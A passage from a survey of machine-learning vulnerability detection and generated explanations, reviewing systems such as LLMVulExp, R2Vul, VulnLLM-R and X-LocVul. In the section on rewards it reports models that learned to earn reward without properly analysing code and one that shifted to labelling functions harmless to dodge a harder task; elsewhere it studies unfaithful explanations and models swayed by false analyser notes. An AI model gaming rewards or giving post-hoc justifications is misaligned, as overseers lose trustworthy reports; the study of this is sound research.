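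Other databases may describe the same flaw differently. CVE-2012-0045 is a flaw in the Linux virtualisation software KVM. According to the CVE entry, KVM mishandles the `0f05` opcode, a code for one processor instruction. The Chinese national database describes the flaw as a mishandling of system calls in certain modes on certain processors. Han and colleagues regard such differences as complementary views rather than errors. A generated description that matched the Chinese text would still score poorly against the CVE entry.

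Big-Vul wrongly labels many functions as vulnerable and pairs them with the CVE description of a flaw elsewhere, so the reference text can describe a flaw that the function does not have. Training on such pairs teaches a generator to describe absent flaws, and testing on them gives it higher scores for doing so.

### Key aspects of silent security patches

A model can avoid some of the stock phrasing by writing individual facts rather than a whole CVE description. *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to silent patches, which are commits that fix a vulnerability without announcing it. Developers who use the affected library may not learn that they need to update until a CVE entry appears. The entry for one Linux patch released in September 2016 appeared almost 14 months later.

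Sun and colleagues' system uses a classifier to estimate whether a commit is a security patch. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.89, so a randomly chosen security patch would score higher than a randomly chosen other commit 89% of the time. For the commits it flags, a generator writes four "key aspects": the type of vulnerability, its root cause, the means of attack and the impact. They trained a separate model for each aspect, each with a CodeBERT encoder and a transformer decoder, to keep the aspects from interfering with one another.

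The training data came from 8,946 security patches in 2,017 code repositories. To obtain the reference texts, Sun and colleagues used language models to extract the four aspects from entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, which reuses CVE descriptions. Two of the researchers checked the results for 4,432 reports by hand. When an entry lacked an aspect, the team took it from IBM X-Force, a commercial database with more complete but more general descriptions.

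The generator has an easier task than VulTeller in one respect, because its input includes a patch, which shows what the developers changed. If the patch adds a length check, the missing check was probably the flaw. When a classifier flags code that hasn't been fixed, the developer has no patch to give the generator.

The table shows ROUGE-L for each aspect and type of input. "Changed code" means the lines that the patch added or deleted, and "all code" also includes the unchanged lines around them.

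| Input | Type | Root cause | Means of attack | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message | 43.9 | 27.8 | 32.9 | 33.7 |
| Changed code | 37.7 | 29.7 | 35.3 | 32.5 |
| All code | 38.5 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 30.7 |
| Message and changed code | 45.4 | 31.4 | 36.1 | 36.9 |
| Message and all code | 45.3 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

The message helped more with the type and the impact, while the code helped more with the root cause and the means of attack. Some messages name the flaw, such as one that begins "Fixed out of bounds error". A developer who wants to keep a patch silent would avoid such a message, so the rows without messages are probably the better guide for truly silent patches.

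The scores for the means of attack show that stock phrasing remains a problem. An LSTM, an older type of network with no pretraining on code or text, scored 35.3, almost as much as CodeBERT's 36.0 with the same input. It scored only 11.7 on the type of vulnerability, compared with CodeBERT's 45.3. Sun and colleagues explain that many of the reference texts for the means of attack came from IBM X-Force and were as general as "sending specially-crafted files". A model can learn to repeat such phrases without learning much about the code.

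The generator's own texts are often just as general. Sun and colleagues print its output for six commits from a small user experiment. For five of the six, the generator gave the root cause as improper validation of input, in nearly the same words each time. Two of the six were not security patches, but the classifier had flagged them and the generator described a vulnerability in each. For one of these, a commit to OkHttp, a library for sending web requests, it reported remote code execution caused by improper validation of user input.

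Sun and colleagues present the key aspects as explanations of the classifier's predictions. But the generator uses nothing from the classifier except the flag, so its description of the OkHttp commit does not show why the classifier flagged it.

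## Language models trained to give the verdict and the explanation together

Researchers have also trained single language models to classify a function and explain the result, so the same weights produce both the label and the explanation. The explanation could then be evidence of how the model reached its label, unlike one from a separate explainer that receives only the code and the flag. Whether it is evidence depends partly on whether the model writes the label or the explanation first, and partly on the explanations it was trained on. A larger language model, the teacher, usually writes these training explanations because few human-written ones exist.

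### A teacher that already knows the flaw

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced LLMVulExp in *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models* and extended it in 2025. They gave a teacher model a vulnerable function, the category of its flaw, and supporting material such as the CVE description or commit message. The teacher then wrote where the flaw is and why the code is unsafe. GPT-3.5 was the teacher for 40,491 samples from SeVC, which contains many artificial programs, and 9,161 functions from DiverseVul. DeepSeek-V3 was the teacher for 4,041 functions from PrimeVul. Smaller student models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, learned to produce both the label and the explanation from the code alone.

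For the QEMU function, the teacher would receive the code, the category CWE-125 and the CVE description. The student would receive only the code and learn to write the four parts below in order. The example's wording is invented, but it follows LLMVulExp's format.

| Part | Text the student learns to write |
|---|---|
| Label | This function is vulnerable. |
| Category | CWE-125, out-of-bounds read |
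| Location | `int value = s->edid_blob[s->reg];` |
| Explanation | Each call increments `s->reg`, and no check compares it with the size of the array, so later calls read past the end. |

For a harmless function, the student learns to write a fixed sentence such as "There are no security issues".

During training, the student predicts each token of the target text from the code and the tokens before it. Its weights change to reduce

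loss = −Σ_t log p(token_t given the code and the earlier tokens).

The label is only a few tokens long and the explanation may be a hundred, so most of the loss depends on how closely the student reproduces the teacher's wording.

Adjusting all 13 billion weights would be expensive, so Mao and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction to it:

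W′ = W + BA,

apart from a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns contains about 26 million numbers. With the rank of 16 that Mao and colleagues chose, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 164,000 numbers, or 0.6% as many.

### A perfect score that needs explaining

On SeVC, Mao and colleagues first trained a separate student for each of four kinds of flaw and named that kind in the prompt. The students averaged an F1 of 92.4%, compared with 46.0% for CodeLlama before training. But the much smaller CodeBERT reached 92.2%, so the larger model was barely better at detection on this easy test.

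The next table shows how well LLMVulExp and four other classifiers told vulnerable from harmless functions in the other two datasets.

| Classifier | DiverseVul precision | DiverseVul recall | DiverseVul F1 | PrimeVul precision | PrimeVul recall | PrimeVul F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMVulExp | 100% | 97.7% | 98.8% | 29.5% | 61.1% | 39.8% |
| LineVul | 100% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 25.8% | 47.8% | 33.5% |
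| CodeT5 | 100% | 62.9% | 77.2% | 18.2% | 61.1% | 28.0% |
| CodeBERT | 100% | 61.1% | 75.9% | 19.6% | 60.1% | 29.6% |
| CausalVul | 100% | 60.7% | 75.5% | 20.2% | 59.4% | 30.1% |

A precision of 100% means that none of the five classifiers flagged any harmless functions in DiverseVul. Mao and colleagues suggest that the harmless functions were easy to recognise. They also write that the test set kept the dataset's natural proportions, which would mean roughly 33,000 harmless functions. The best model Chen and colleagues trained on DiverseVul flagged 3.5% of harmless functions, and at that rate it would have raised more than 1,000 false alarms on this test set. In *LLaVul*, Jararweh, Adams and colleagues (2025) tested CodeBERT on an even mix of vulnerable and harmless functions from the same dataset. Its recall was 62%, almost the same as in the table, but its precision was 77%.

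The labels make the result even harder to believe. According to the manual checks that Ding and colleagues compared, about 40% of the functions labelled vulnerable in DiverseVul are not vulnerable. With a recall of 97.7%, LLMVulExp must have flagged nearly all of these mislabelled functions, yet it flagged none of the functions labelled harmless.

The calculation may have included only vulnerable functions, as in Lira and colleagues' test of Claude Haiku 4.5, in which case no flag could be false. A less simple explanation is that some irrelevant feature, such as formatting, might separate the vulnerable functions from the harmless ones. But the other four classifiers could have learned that feature too, and they missed almost four in ten of the vulnerable functions. Until someone finds the cause, the 98.8% is not evidence that LLMVulExp can tell vulnerable code from harmless code.

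The PrimeVul results are more believable, and LLMVulExp is still ahead. They aren't comparable with StarCoder2's 18.05% in Ding and colleagues' test, because Mao and colleagues used only ten categories and split the data themselves, apparently at random. About seven in ten of LLMVulExp's flags were false, a similar share to SVulD's. Each false flag comes with a category, a location and an explanation, because the student model has learned to follow the words "This function is vulnerable" with a description of a flaw.

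### How people rated the explanations

Two of the researchers rated explanations for 224 vulnerable functions from DiverseVul and 197 from PrimeVul. An explanation counted as accurate if it correctly identified the flaw, clear if a developer could easily follow it, and actionable if it gave practical advice on fixing the flaw. DeepSeek-V3, used as an LLM judge, rated the same explanations, and its figures are in brackets.

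| Explanations | Accurate | Clear | Actionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseVul, student | 57.4% (62.9%) | 96.7% (90.9%) | 82.7% (61.4%) | 51.3% (59.9%) |
| DiverseVul, teacher | 84.3% (89.3%) | 99.0% (97.5%) | 83.2% (85.3%) | 71.1% (85.3%) |
| PrimeVul, student | 43.8% (46.5%) | 71.4% (73.5%) | 42.7% (47.0%) | 41.6% (46.5%) |
| PrimeVul, teacher | 93.0% (94.6%) | 97.8% (99.5%) | 90.3% (93.5%) | 90.3% (93.0%) |

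For DiverseVul, 96.7% of the student's explanations were clear but only 57.4% were accurate, so at least 39% were clear but inaccurate. Common errors included marking the wrong line and describing a symptom, such as a crash, instead of its cause. The teacher also made mistakes, although it was given the category of each flaw, and the student learned from texts that contained such mistakes.

The student's explanations on PrimeVul may be more accurate than their overall rating suggests. The size of the rated sample suggests that Mao and colleagues drew it from all the vulnerable test functions, including those the student had labelled harmless. If so, about 72% of the student's explanations were accurate when it detected a flaw. The ratings do not cover false alarms.

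The researchers and the LLM judge agreed moderately well on accuracy, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.52 and 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the clarity of the student's explanations for DiverseVul, kappa was only 0.04 because almost every text passed. Judging from the figures, the two sides still agreed on about 89% of those texts. They did disagree on actionability, where their ratings matched only about 58% of the time.

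Human ratings can also miss serious errors. Mao and colleagues present one explanation from SeVC as meeting all three criteria. The program reserves memory on the stack, the area for a function's temporary data, and then wrongly releases it with `delete`. The explanation identifies this mistake but recommends `free` instead, which is also an error because the program releases stack memory automatically when the function returns.

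### Does learning to explain improve detection?

Mao and colleagues trained a second student on the same data without the explanations. They compared the two students by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories, weighting rare and common ones equally. The student trained with explanations did slightly worse on SeVC (70.8% against 72.0%) and DiverseVul (69.9% against 71.0%), but better on PrimeVul (20.7% against 18.2%). They conclude that writing explanations helps a model understand difficult flaws.

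This is possible, but the evidence is weak. PrimeVul's test set has only about 400 vulnerable functions in ten categories, so a few more correct answers in a rare category could account for much of the difference. Mao and colleagues also lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with other splits of the data. Their most striking result is that micro-F1, which counts every function equally, rose from 88.7% to 93.2%, but a program that called every function harmless would score about 98% if the test set kept PrimeVul's proportions.

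The quality of the explanations may matter more than whether they are included. A smaller student, CodeLlama-7B, reached a macro-F1 of 20.5% on PrimeVul when trained on DeepSeek-V3's explanations, but 16.4% when trained on CodeLlama-13B's.

VulLLM uses explanation mainly to improve detection. In *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained one model on three separate tasks, each with its own instruction. Given a function, the model outputs a label, the vulnerable lines or an interpretation of the flaw. They counted the lines that a patch deletes as the vulnerable ones, so a patch that only adds a missing check provides no lines to mark.

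GPT-4 wrote the interpretations in five steps. It first judged whether the function was buggy. It was then given the correct answer and described the flaw. Next, it received the CVE description to check its own against, and named the vulnerable lines. After receiving the true lines, it listed the code connected to them. Finally, it combined everything into one interpretation. This procedure corrects GPT-4 after each attempt, whereas LLMVulExp's teacher model is given the answer at the start. But the student model is trained only on the final text, which leaves out GPT-4's earlier mistakes.

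Across six datasets, VulLLM's F1 was 8% higher than that of UniXcoder, the best of seven earlier models. Under attacks designed to mislead the models, it was 68% higher. VulLLM is built on much larger language models than UniXcoder, so size may account for some of the gain. Because labeling and interpretation are separate tasks, VulLLM could label a function harmless and then describe a flaw in it when asked for an interpretation.

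LLaVul, built by Jararweh and colleagues, was trained on even more text but detects flaws poorly. An encoder turns the code into vectors, and a trained matrix converts these into vectors that a seven-billion-parameter language model can process alongside a question. Llama-3.1-8B generated the training data, about 407,000 questions and answers on 105,000 functions, from existing descriptions of the code and its flaws.

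LLaVul's answers resembled the reference answers much more closely than general models' answers did, with a ROUGE-L of 35 against at most 16. But the references came from the same process as its training data, so LLaVul had an advantage in wording. One question was about the impact of a flaw in QPDF, a program for processing PDF files. According to the reference, the flaw could exhaust the stack and crash the program. LLaVul instead described a buffer under-read triggered by "a crafted document", a phrase typical of CVE descriptions.

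LLaVul was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, when it generated text to label functions from an even mix of vulnerable and harmless code. Tested as an ordinary classifier alongside encoders such as CodeBERT, it was right 75% of the time. A model can therefore learn to answer questions about flaws fluently even when its generated verdicts on whether code is vulnerable are close to chance.

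### Training on sound and flawed reasoning

*R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a student model on both sound and flawed explanations so that it can learn to reject the flawed ones. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote one of each for every function. For the sound explanation, the teacher received the true label and, if the function was vulnerable, the category and CVE description. For the flawed explanation, it received the opposite label and had to justify it.

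The student learns to prefer the sound text y⁺ to the flawed text y⁻. If P(y) is the probability that the student assigns to a text, its odds are P(y) / (1 − P(y)). Let q be the odds of the sound text divided by the odds of the flawed one. The training loss is

loss = L + λ × (−log(q / (1 + q))),

where L is the usual loss for reproducing the sound text and λ is 0.3. When the two texts have equal odds, q is 1 and the expression in brackets is 0.69. When the sound text has three times the odds of the flawed one, the expression falls to 0.29.

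On C code, a student model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an F1 of 76.8% when trained with R2Vul. The same model scored 70.8% when trained only on sound explanations and 73.9% when trained as an ordinary classifier that gives no explanation. On this test, learning to explain lowered the score unless the student also learned from flawed explanations. The test sets were balanced. On a Java test with ten harmless functions for every vulnerable one, R2Vul's F1 fell to 39.2%, which was still higher than the other two training methods scored.

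The flawed texts all have the wrong label, so the student can pick out the sound text just by identifying the correct label. Training never pairs two texts that both call a function vulnerable, with one naming the real flaw and the other an imaginary one. The method therefore doesn't directly discourage a correct label with a wrong reason.

*TitanCA* (2026), which describes a larger system that includes R2Vul, observes that a developer who recognises an explanation as wrong may dismiss the whole warning, even when the function is vulnerable. It also reports that training with R2Vul reduced how often developers dismissed valid alerts.

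GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored R2Vul's explanations 4.5 to 4.8 out of 5 for completeness and clarity, and about 3.8 for actionability. Two outside security specialists ranked R2Vul's explanations first for 92 and 93 of 100 functions. However, none of the criteria directly measured whether an explanation was correct, and the competing models were weak. One of them, MSIVD, flagged nearly every function as vulnerable. For a Java function that lets an attacker choose where to create a directory, it described a flaw in the function `vrrp_print_json` in Keepalived, an unrelated program that also appeared in CodeBERT's description of the MongoDB flaw.

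### Teachers that have to find the flaw

A teacher model that is given the answer can write a good explanation of a flaw it could not have found. Without the answer, Weyssow and colleagues' teacher reached an F1 of at most 66.7% on C code, about the same as a program that flags everything. The explanations it writes for the student show what a finished explanation looks like, but not how to search for a flaw. In the QEMU function, a teacher that is told about the out-of-bounds read can go straight to `s->reg` without considering, as it otherwise would have to, whether the missing lock matters or whether the calling code might limit the index.

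Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, compared the two kinds of teaching. In one version, the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, received the code with the category, the description of the flaw, the commit message and the patch. In the other, it received only what the student would have and produced eight analyses of each sample. A second language model compared these with the known root cause and discarded those that were wrong. The student, Qwen3-4B, was then tested on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. It passed a pair only if it found the actual flaw in the vulnerable function and reported that the patched one no longer had it.

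The student of the uninformed teacher passed about three times as many pairs as the student of the informed teacher, a relative gain of 201.7%. The informed teacher's student often produced CVE numbers and flaw types unrelated to the code it was given. Its teacher had such facts in its input, and the student learned to include them in its output without having that input. Removing the teacher's reasoning and keeping only final answers that did not reveal the supplied facts raised this student's score by 37%, but it still scored far below the other student.

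The two sets of training texts also differed in filtering. Wrong analyses were discarded only from the uninformed teacher's texts, which removed the samples that teacher found hardest, so part of the gain may come from the filtering. But the invented CVE numbers are a direct result of giving the teacher facts that the student cannot see. R2Vul's prompts carry the same risk because they ask the teacher to relate its explanation to the CVE description.

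Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained VulnLLM-R on analyses from uninformed teachers. They had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B analyse each sample eight times and kept the shortest analysis that led to the right answer. If every attempt failed, the teachers tried again with written guidance on the vulnerability category, such as a reminder to check for symbolic links in file paths. This yielded about 30% more usable samples. The guidance may have indicated what to look for, but it was less specific than a CVE description, and the student never received it.

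The resulting model has seven billion parameters and outperformed both its teachers in Nie and colleagues' tests. As part of an agent that can look up other functions, it found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five widely used projects. Its training has a weakness that Li and colleagues' lacks. The filter checks only the final answer, so it can keep examples in which a teacher reached the right label and category by faulty reasoning. *Beyond True or False* (2026), which introduces another model of this type, DAGVul, found faulty reasoning behind 30.3% of language models' correct verdicts.

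Rewarding a model for correct labels creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues report that models trained this way learned to earn the reward without analysing the code properly, and that rewarding the correct root cause worked better. Nie and colleagues gave the highest reward when both the label and the category were correct, and their model began to label more functions harmless. They suspect that it had learned to avoid the harder task of naming a category.

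### Label first or text first

LLMVulExp writes its label before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the label. The explanation might still be faithful, since the model produces both from the same internal representation of the code, but its training doesn't encourage this. If the student flags the QEMU function because of the name `i2c`, it still reduces its loss by writing about the missing check, because that is what the teacher's text describes. Better training of this kind would therefore make the explanations more correct without making them more faithful.

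R2Vul and VulnLLM-R write their reasoning before the label, so the reasoning can influence the label. But R2Vul may choose the label as it begins its reasoning. The teacher's explanations start with the heading "Specific Code Constructs" for vulnerable functions and "Analysis of Code Safety" for harmless ones. Once the student has written one of these headings, it has in effect chosen a label, and the rest of the text may only justify that choice.

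VulnLLM-R provides better evidence that the text contributes something. Nie and colleagues trained another version of the model to answer without reasoning, and it did worse, especially on categories absent from the training data. The comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from writing the text at test time or from learning from the teachers' analyses. In another experiment, they cut the model's reasoning short and made it answer at once, which sometimes improved the results. If a model can reach its verdict without finishing its reasoning, it didn't need the missing part. Testing whether it needed the remaining text requires altering that text and checking whether the label changes.

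## Passing information between classifier and explainer

A classifier and a language model can also remain separate and pass information to each other. Text that the language model writes from the classifier's findings may contain some information about the classifier. The classifier can also take the language model's text as input, and the text can then affect the verdict.

### From a flag to a line to an explanation

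X-LocVul, the system that Le and Huynh examine, chains three models: a classifier built on UniXcoder, a line locator built on the code-generating model CodeT5, and an explainer that uses Qwen2.5-Coder, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The explainer receives the function and can also receive the CWE category and line that the first two models predict. It states the type of flaw, the evidence for it and its root cause, and suggests a repair.

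CodeT5 writes a statement rather than selecting one from the function, so the result often differs from the real code in a name or a punctuation mark. About 91% of its statements matched no line of the function exactly. The system therefore picks the line with the most similar spelling. For the QEMU function, it would pick the right line if CodeT5 wrote `value = s->edid_blob[reg];`, but if CodeT5 wrote `s->reg += 1;`, it would pick `s->reg++;`, which isn't the line that reads past the array. In Le and Huynh's test, the system picked a flawed line 83.8% of the time.

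The predicted categories are much less reliable. Their macro-F1 was only 10% even when Le and Huynh gave them as much weight in training as the verdict. Learning the categories didn't help the classifier find flaws either. Its F1 for vulnerable functions was 7.7% when trained on true categories and 8.2% when trained on shuffled ones. A category in the final text is therefore poor evidence of why the classifier reached its verdict, even though the same classifier produced both.

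### Predicted and true hints

To find out what the hints contribute, Le and Huynh gave the explainer 50 vulnerable functions, five from each of ten categories, with four different sets of information. Two people rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on four criteria and marked those with an unsupported claim. The table shows the averages.

| The explainer receives | Root cause | Evidence | Category | Repair | Unsupported claims |
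|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 1.40 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Function and predicted line | 1.34 | 3.42 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Function, predicted line and category | 1.40 | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 86% |
| Function, true line and category | 1.86 | 4.43 | 3.70 | 1.59 | 87% |

Le and Huynh made 15 comparisons and applied a Holm correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when there are many tests. Three differences remained significant. Supplying the predicted line improved the evidence score, and replacing the predicted line with the true line and category improved both the evidence and category scores. Adding the predicted category to the predicted line did not significantly improve any score, which is unsurprising because the predicted category is usually wrong.

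The predicted line made the explanations look better supported without making them more correct. Readers may trust a description more when it appears next to a real line of code, but the root-cause score stayed near the bottom of the scale. Some of the gain from true information may also be superficial, since the explainer could raise its category score by copying the category from its input.

Even when the explainer was given the true line and category, its average root-cause score rose only from 1.34 to 1.86, and the difference was not significant after correction. A better classifier or locator would therefore do little for this explainer, though a larger language model might make better use of the same hints. The experiment also leaves out cases where part of the chain produced no output, and it uses only one explanation per function and condition, although the explainer's output is partly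 random.

### How errors travel down the chain

Later stages can introduce errors even when the classifier is right. In an early run on CVE-2017-13036, an out-of-bounds read in tcpdump, the classifier picked the right category, but the locator chose a line that only tests how much detail to print. The explainer correctly described a missing bounds check but wrongly called the flaw a "buffer overflow".

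The pipeline also loses information between stages. The locator passes on its top-ranked line without a score, so the explainer's input doesn't show whether that line scored far above the next one or only slightly above it. Le and Huynh suggest passing several lines with their scores, and giving no explanation when the evidence is too weak, but they have not tested either idea.

It is tempting to estimate the reliability of the whole chain by multiplying the scores of its parts. Let S₁ mean that the classifier flags a vulnerable function, S₂ that the locator finds the right line, and S₃ that the explanation is right. Then

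P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × P(S₃ given S₁ and S₂).

Each factor after the first applies only to functions on which the earlier stages succeeded. Le and Huynh measured the stages on different functions, so they do not multiply the scores. In an invented example, the locator is right for 80% of functions, and the explainer is right for 50% of functions when given the true line. The product is 40%. But if both models do better on short functions, the explainer may be right for 60% of the functions that the locator got right, which makes the true figure 48%.

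The later stages are also of no use if the classifier flags none of the vulnerable functions. Le and Huynh tested the classifier on more recent code with a threshold chosen on earlier data. It still tended to give vulnerable functions higher probabilities than harmless ones (AUC 0.78), but none of the vulnerable functions reached the threshold. Three of the five trained versions flagged a few harmless functions, so the explainer would have had only false alarms to explain. The other two flagged nothing.

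The same problem affects the system's estimated time savings. Running the classifier first cut the average processing time by 47% on a set of 200 functions, because it removed 95 of the 100 harmless ones. In that calculation, all 100 vulnerable functions go on to the later stages. In the main test, the classifier found fewer than 5% of the vulnerable functions. At that rate, the system would save much more time but explain hardly any flaws.

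### When the finding is false

Le and Huynh's explanation experiment used only vulnerable functions (50 in total), so it does not show what the explainer writes when the classifier wrongly flags a safe function. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied false findings, but theirs came from a rule-based analyser instead of a neural classifier. The analyser lists a function's risky operations, the checks that protect them and any missing checks. Language models read this list with the code and decided whether the function was vulnerable.

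Liu and Gao falsified some of the notes and compared each model's verdicts after true and false notes about the same operations. For one vulnerable function, a false note described a `pps_id >= 0` check on a line that contained only `return -1;`. Such false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate for vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%. Detection fell by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of the seven models tested later.

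False alarms on patched functions, by contrast, did not make any of the models significantly less accurate. When the notes falsely claimed that a check was missing, deepseek-chat correctly classified 79% of the functions as not vulnerable, compared with 67% when the notes were true. The false claim led it to examine the operation, where it found the check.

This is encouraging for systems like X-LocVul, because a classifier's flag is also an alarm. But Liu and Gao's alarms made specific claims that a model could refute by reading the function, and a bare flag makes no such claim. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) told language models only that an automated analysis had marked a function "VULNERABLE" or "SAFE". The table shows how many percentage points more often four of the eight models flagged PrimeVul functions after "VULNERABLE" than after "SAFE".

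| Model | Vulnerable functions | Harmless functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |

Giving the models a prior verdict changed how readily they flagged code, but hardly improved their ability to tell vulnerable functions from harmless ones. GPT-5.2's answers even shifted in the opposite direction from the verdict it was given. If a classifier passes only its flag to a language model, the model may therefore agree without having found a reason in the code.

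X-LocVul's explainer has even less room to disagree, since its task is to describe a flaw and propose a repair. Liu and Gao's best remedy had the model check each claim against the code in a separate step, then showed it which claims had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy after false assurances by 12 points. The gain for a second model was half as large and not significant. A similar step could check the line the locator picks before the explainer explains it, although the remedy has been shown to work only for assurances.

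### Asking a language model about another model's decision

X-LocVul's explainer describes the flaw. In *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) instead used GPT-4 to explain a classifier's decisions, though for a different task, code-clone detection. Two programs are clones if they do the same thing, even if their code looks different. The classifier, GraphCodeBERT, judged pairs of programs from a programming contest.

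GPT-4 received four or eight example pairs with GraphCodeBERT's labels and confidence scores, along with the pair to be explained and its confidence scores. It had to name the five lines in each program that contributed most to the verdict. Because the examples include GraphCodeBERT's output, GPT-4's explanation could in principle contain evidence about how the classifier works.

In the main result, up to 98% of the explanations were counted as correct, which meant only that they stated the same label as the classifier. GPT-4 could infer that label from which of the two confidence scores was larger. With eight examples instead of four, it matched the classifier's label only 78% of the time.

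Two of the researchers also read 20 explanations and rated 19 as good. All ten explanations generated with eight examples were rated good, including four that had failed to match GraphCodeBERT's verdict. Of the 19 good explanations, 14 cited at least some unhelpful lines. GPT-4 often cited lines that open an input file or print a case number, which appear in solutions to many different contest problems and so are weak evidence that two programs do the same thing. Racharak and colleagues did not test whether changing the cited lines changed GraphCodeBERT's output. The explanations are therefore evidence that GPT-4 could usually read the label from its prompt, but not that it had identified what the classifier's verdict was based on.

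Attributions would tell the language model more about a particular decision. *DCE-LLM* (2025) uses them for another task, removing dead code, which is code that never runs or whose result is never used. A classifier finds the dead code, attribution marks where it is, and a language model explains and removes it. Without the classifier, the F1 for finding unused code fell by about 30%. Without the language model, it fell only from 94.0% to 93.5%, so the classifier did most of the detection. These results only measure detection, and an explanation could be right about the code without reflecting why the classifier marked it.

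### A loop between the two models

Information can also pass in both directions, as in *M2CVD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). A trained classifier and ChatGPT first assess each function separately, and ChatGPT describes any vulnerability it reports. If the two disagree, the system tells ChatGPT that "another expert" reached the opposite verdict and asks it to check again. A second classifier then receives the code with ChatGPT's final verdict and description.

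Wang and colleagues tested the first half of this loop by replacing the classifier's predictions with constant labels. The table shows how often ChatGPT 3.5 was right on the Devign dataset.

| What ChatGPT learns about the classifier's verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.3% |
| Always "vulnerable" | 50.0% |
| Always "not vulnerable" | 52.1% |
| UniXcoder's actual verdict | 57.6% |

Giving ChatGPT the same verdict for every function produced about half of the improvement, although such a verdict contains no information about any particular function. Asking ChatGPT to look again may have helped in itself. UniXcoder alone was right about 65% of the time, so ChatGPT would have been more accurate if it had copied UniXcoder's verdict. The revised description is evidence about UniXcoder only to the extent that UniXcoder's verdict changed ChatGPT's answer.

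The second half of the loop improved accuracy modestly. With UniXcoder as the second classifier, accuracy rose from 64.8% on code alone to 67.1% with ChatGPT's first answer and 68.3% with the revised one. With CodeBERT, the corresponding figures were 63.6%, 65.5% and 66.1%. These results come from a single random seed, so differences of a point or two may not recur with a different seed.

The description may have helped the second classifier through its presence rather than its content, because it is included only when ChatGPT answers "yes". In one example, a function of over 100 lines from the video software FFmpeg, Wang and colleagues mark a multiplication that may overflow. ChatGPT's description lists six other problems but not the overflow. If the second classifier flagged the function when given this list, the list would have contributed to a correct verdict without naming the marked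 flaw.

*SCALE* (2024) has ChatGPT write ordinary comments on the code. It then inserts each one into the program's syntax tree beside the code that follows the comment, so the classifier receives both together.

### Seven descriptions before the verdict

In VulnLens, the explainer writes the seven descriptions without the true label or words such as "vulnerable", so they don't give the classifier the answer. The explainer can therefore describe new functions in the same way as training functions. Wang and colleagues follow the same rule because their second classifier overfitted when they added descriptions only to training functions known to be vulnerable.

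The classifier in VulnLens uses a language model with seven billion parameters to encode the code and each description. Trad and colleagues keep this encoder frozen, meaning that its weights do not change in training. They train only the layers that combine the text with the code and produce the label, using 1,000 labelled functions. At step i, these layers compute

A_i = attention(H⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, E_i),

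H⁽ⁱ⁾ = W_i × norm(H⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + A_i) + b_i.

H⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ has one vector for each token of the code, and E_i has one for each token of description i. For each code token, cross-attention, so called because it connects two different texts, computes the relevance of each description token and averages the description's vectors, weighted by relevance. The system adds this average to the code token's own vector, rescales the sum ("norm") and transforms it with the learned weights W_i and b_i. It then repeats the process with the next description.

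In the QEMU function, the second description covers memory access and includes the remark that no visible check limits the index. The vector for `reg` could incorporate that information at the second step. The sixth description, on shared state, could later add information about the missing lock to the same vector. The seven steps always run in the same order, and each has its own weights, so the classifier can learn to rely more on some kinds of description than on others.

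### What the text adds

Trad and colleagues compared the full system with three other versions on 526 functions. They trained two of these separately, one on code alone and one on descriptions shuffled among the training functions. The third was the full system with the descriptions removed only at test time.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75.5% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
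| Trained on code alone | 67.9% | 66.4% | 73.7% | 69.9% |
| Text removed at test time | 71.3% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 67.1% |
| Trained on shuffled text | 62.0% | 59.8% | 75.6% | 66.8% |

The full system scores 7.3 points higher in F1 than a separately trained code-only version, which is the best estimate of what the descriptions contribute. Removing the text at test time lowers F1 by 10.1 points, but the full system was trained only on functions with descriptions, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. Trad and colleagues therefore treat the drop as a measure of how much the trained system relies on the text.

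After the removal, the system flagged about 190 functions instead of about 300. Its precision rose, and its accuracy was still higher than that of the version trained on code alone. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost F1 without restoring any text.

Training on shuffled text gave the lowest F1, which suggests that the extra layers do not explain the full system's advantage. However, that comparison has a similar confound, because the descriptions matched their functions in testing but not in training.

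The benefit also depends on which model reads the descriptions. GPT-5.4 wrote them, but its own accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.4% when it received them along with the code. Tang and colleagues found the opposite in VulTriage, where a language model explains what the code does before giving the verdict. On 131 pairs from PrimeVul, removing the explanation lowered accuracy and F1 more than removing either the program-structure information or the CWE knowledge.

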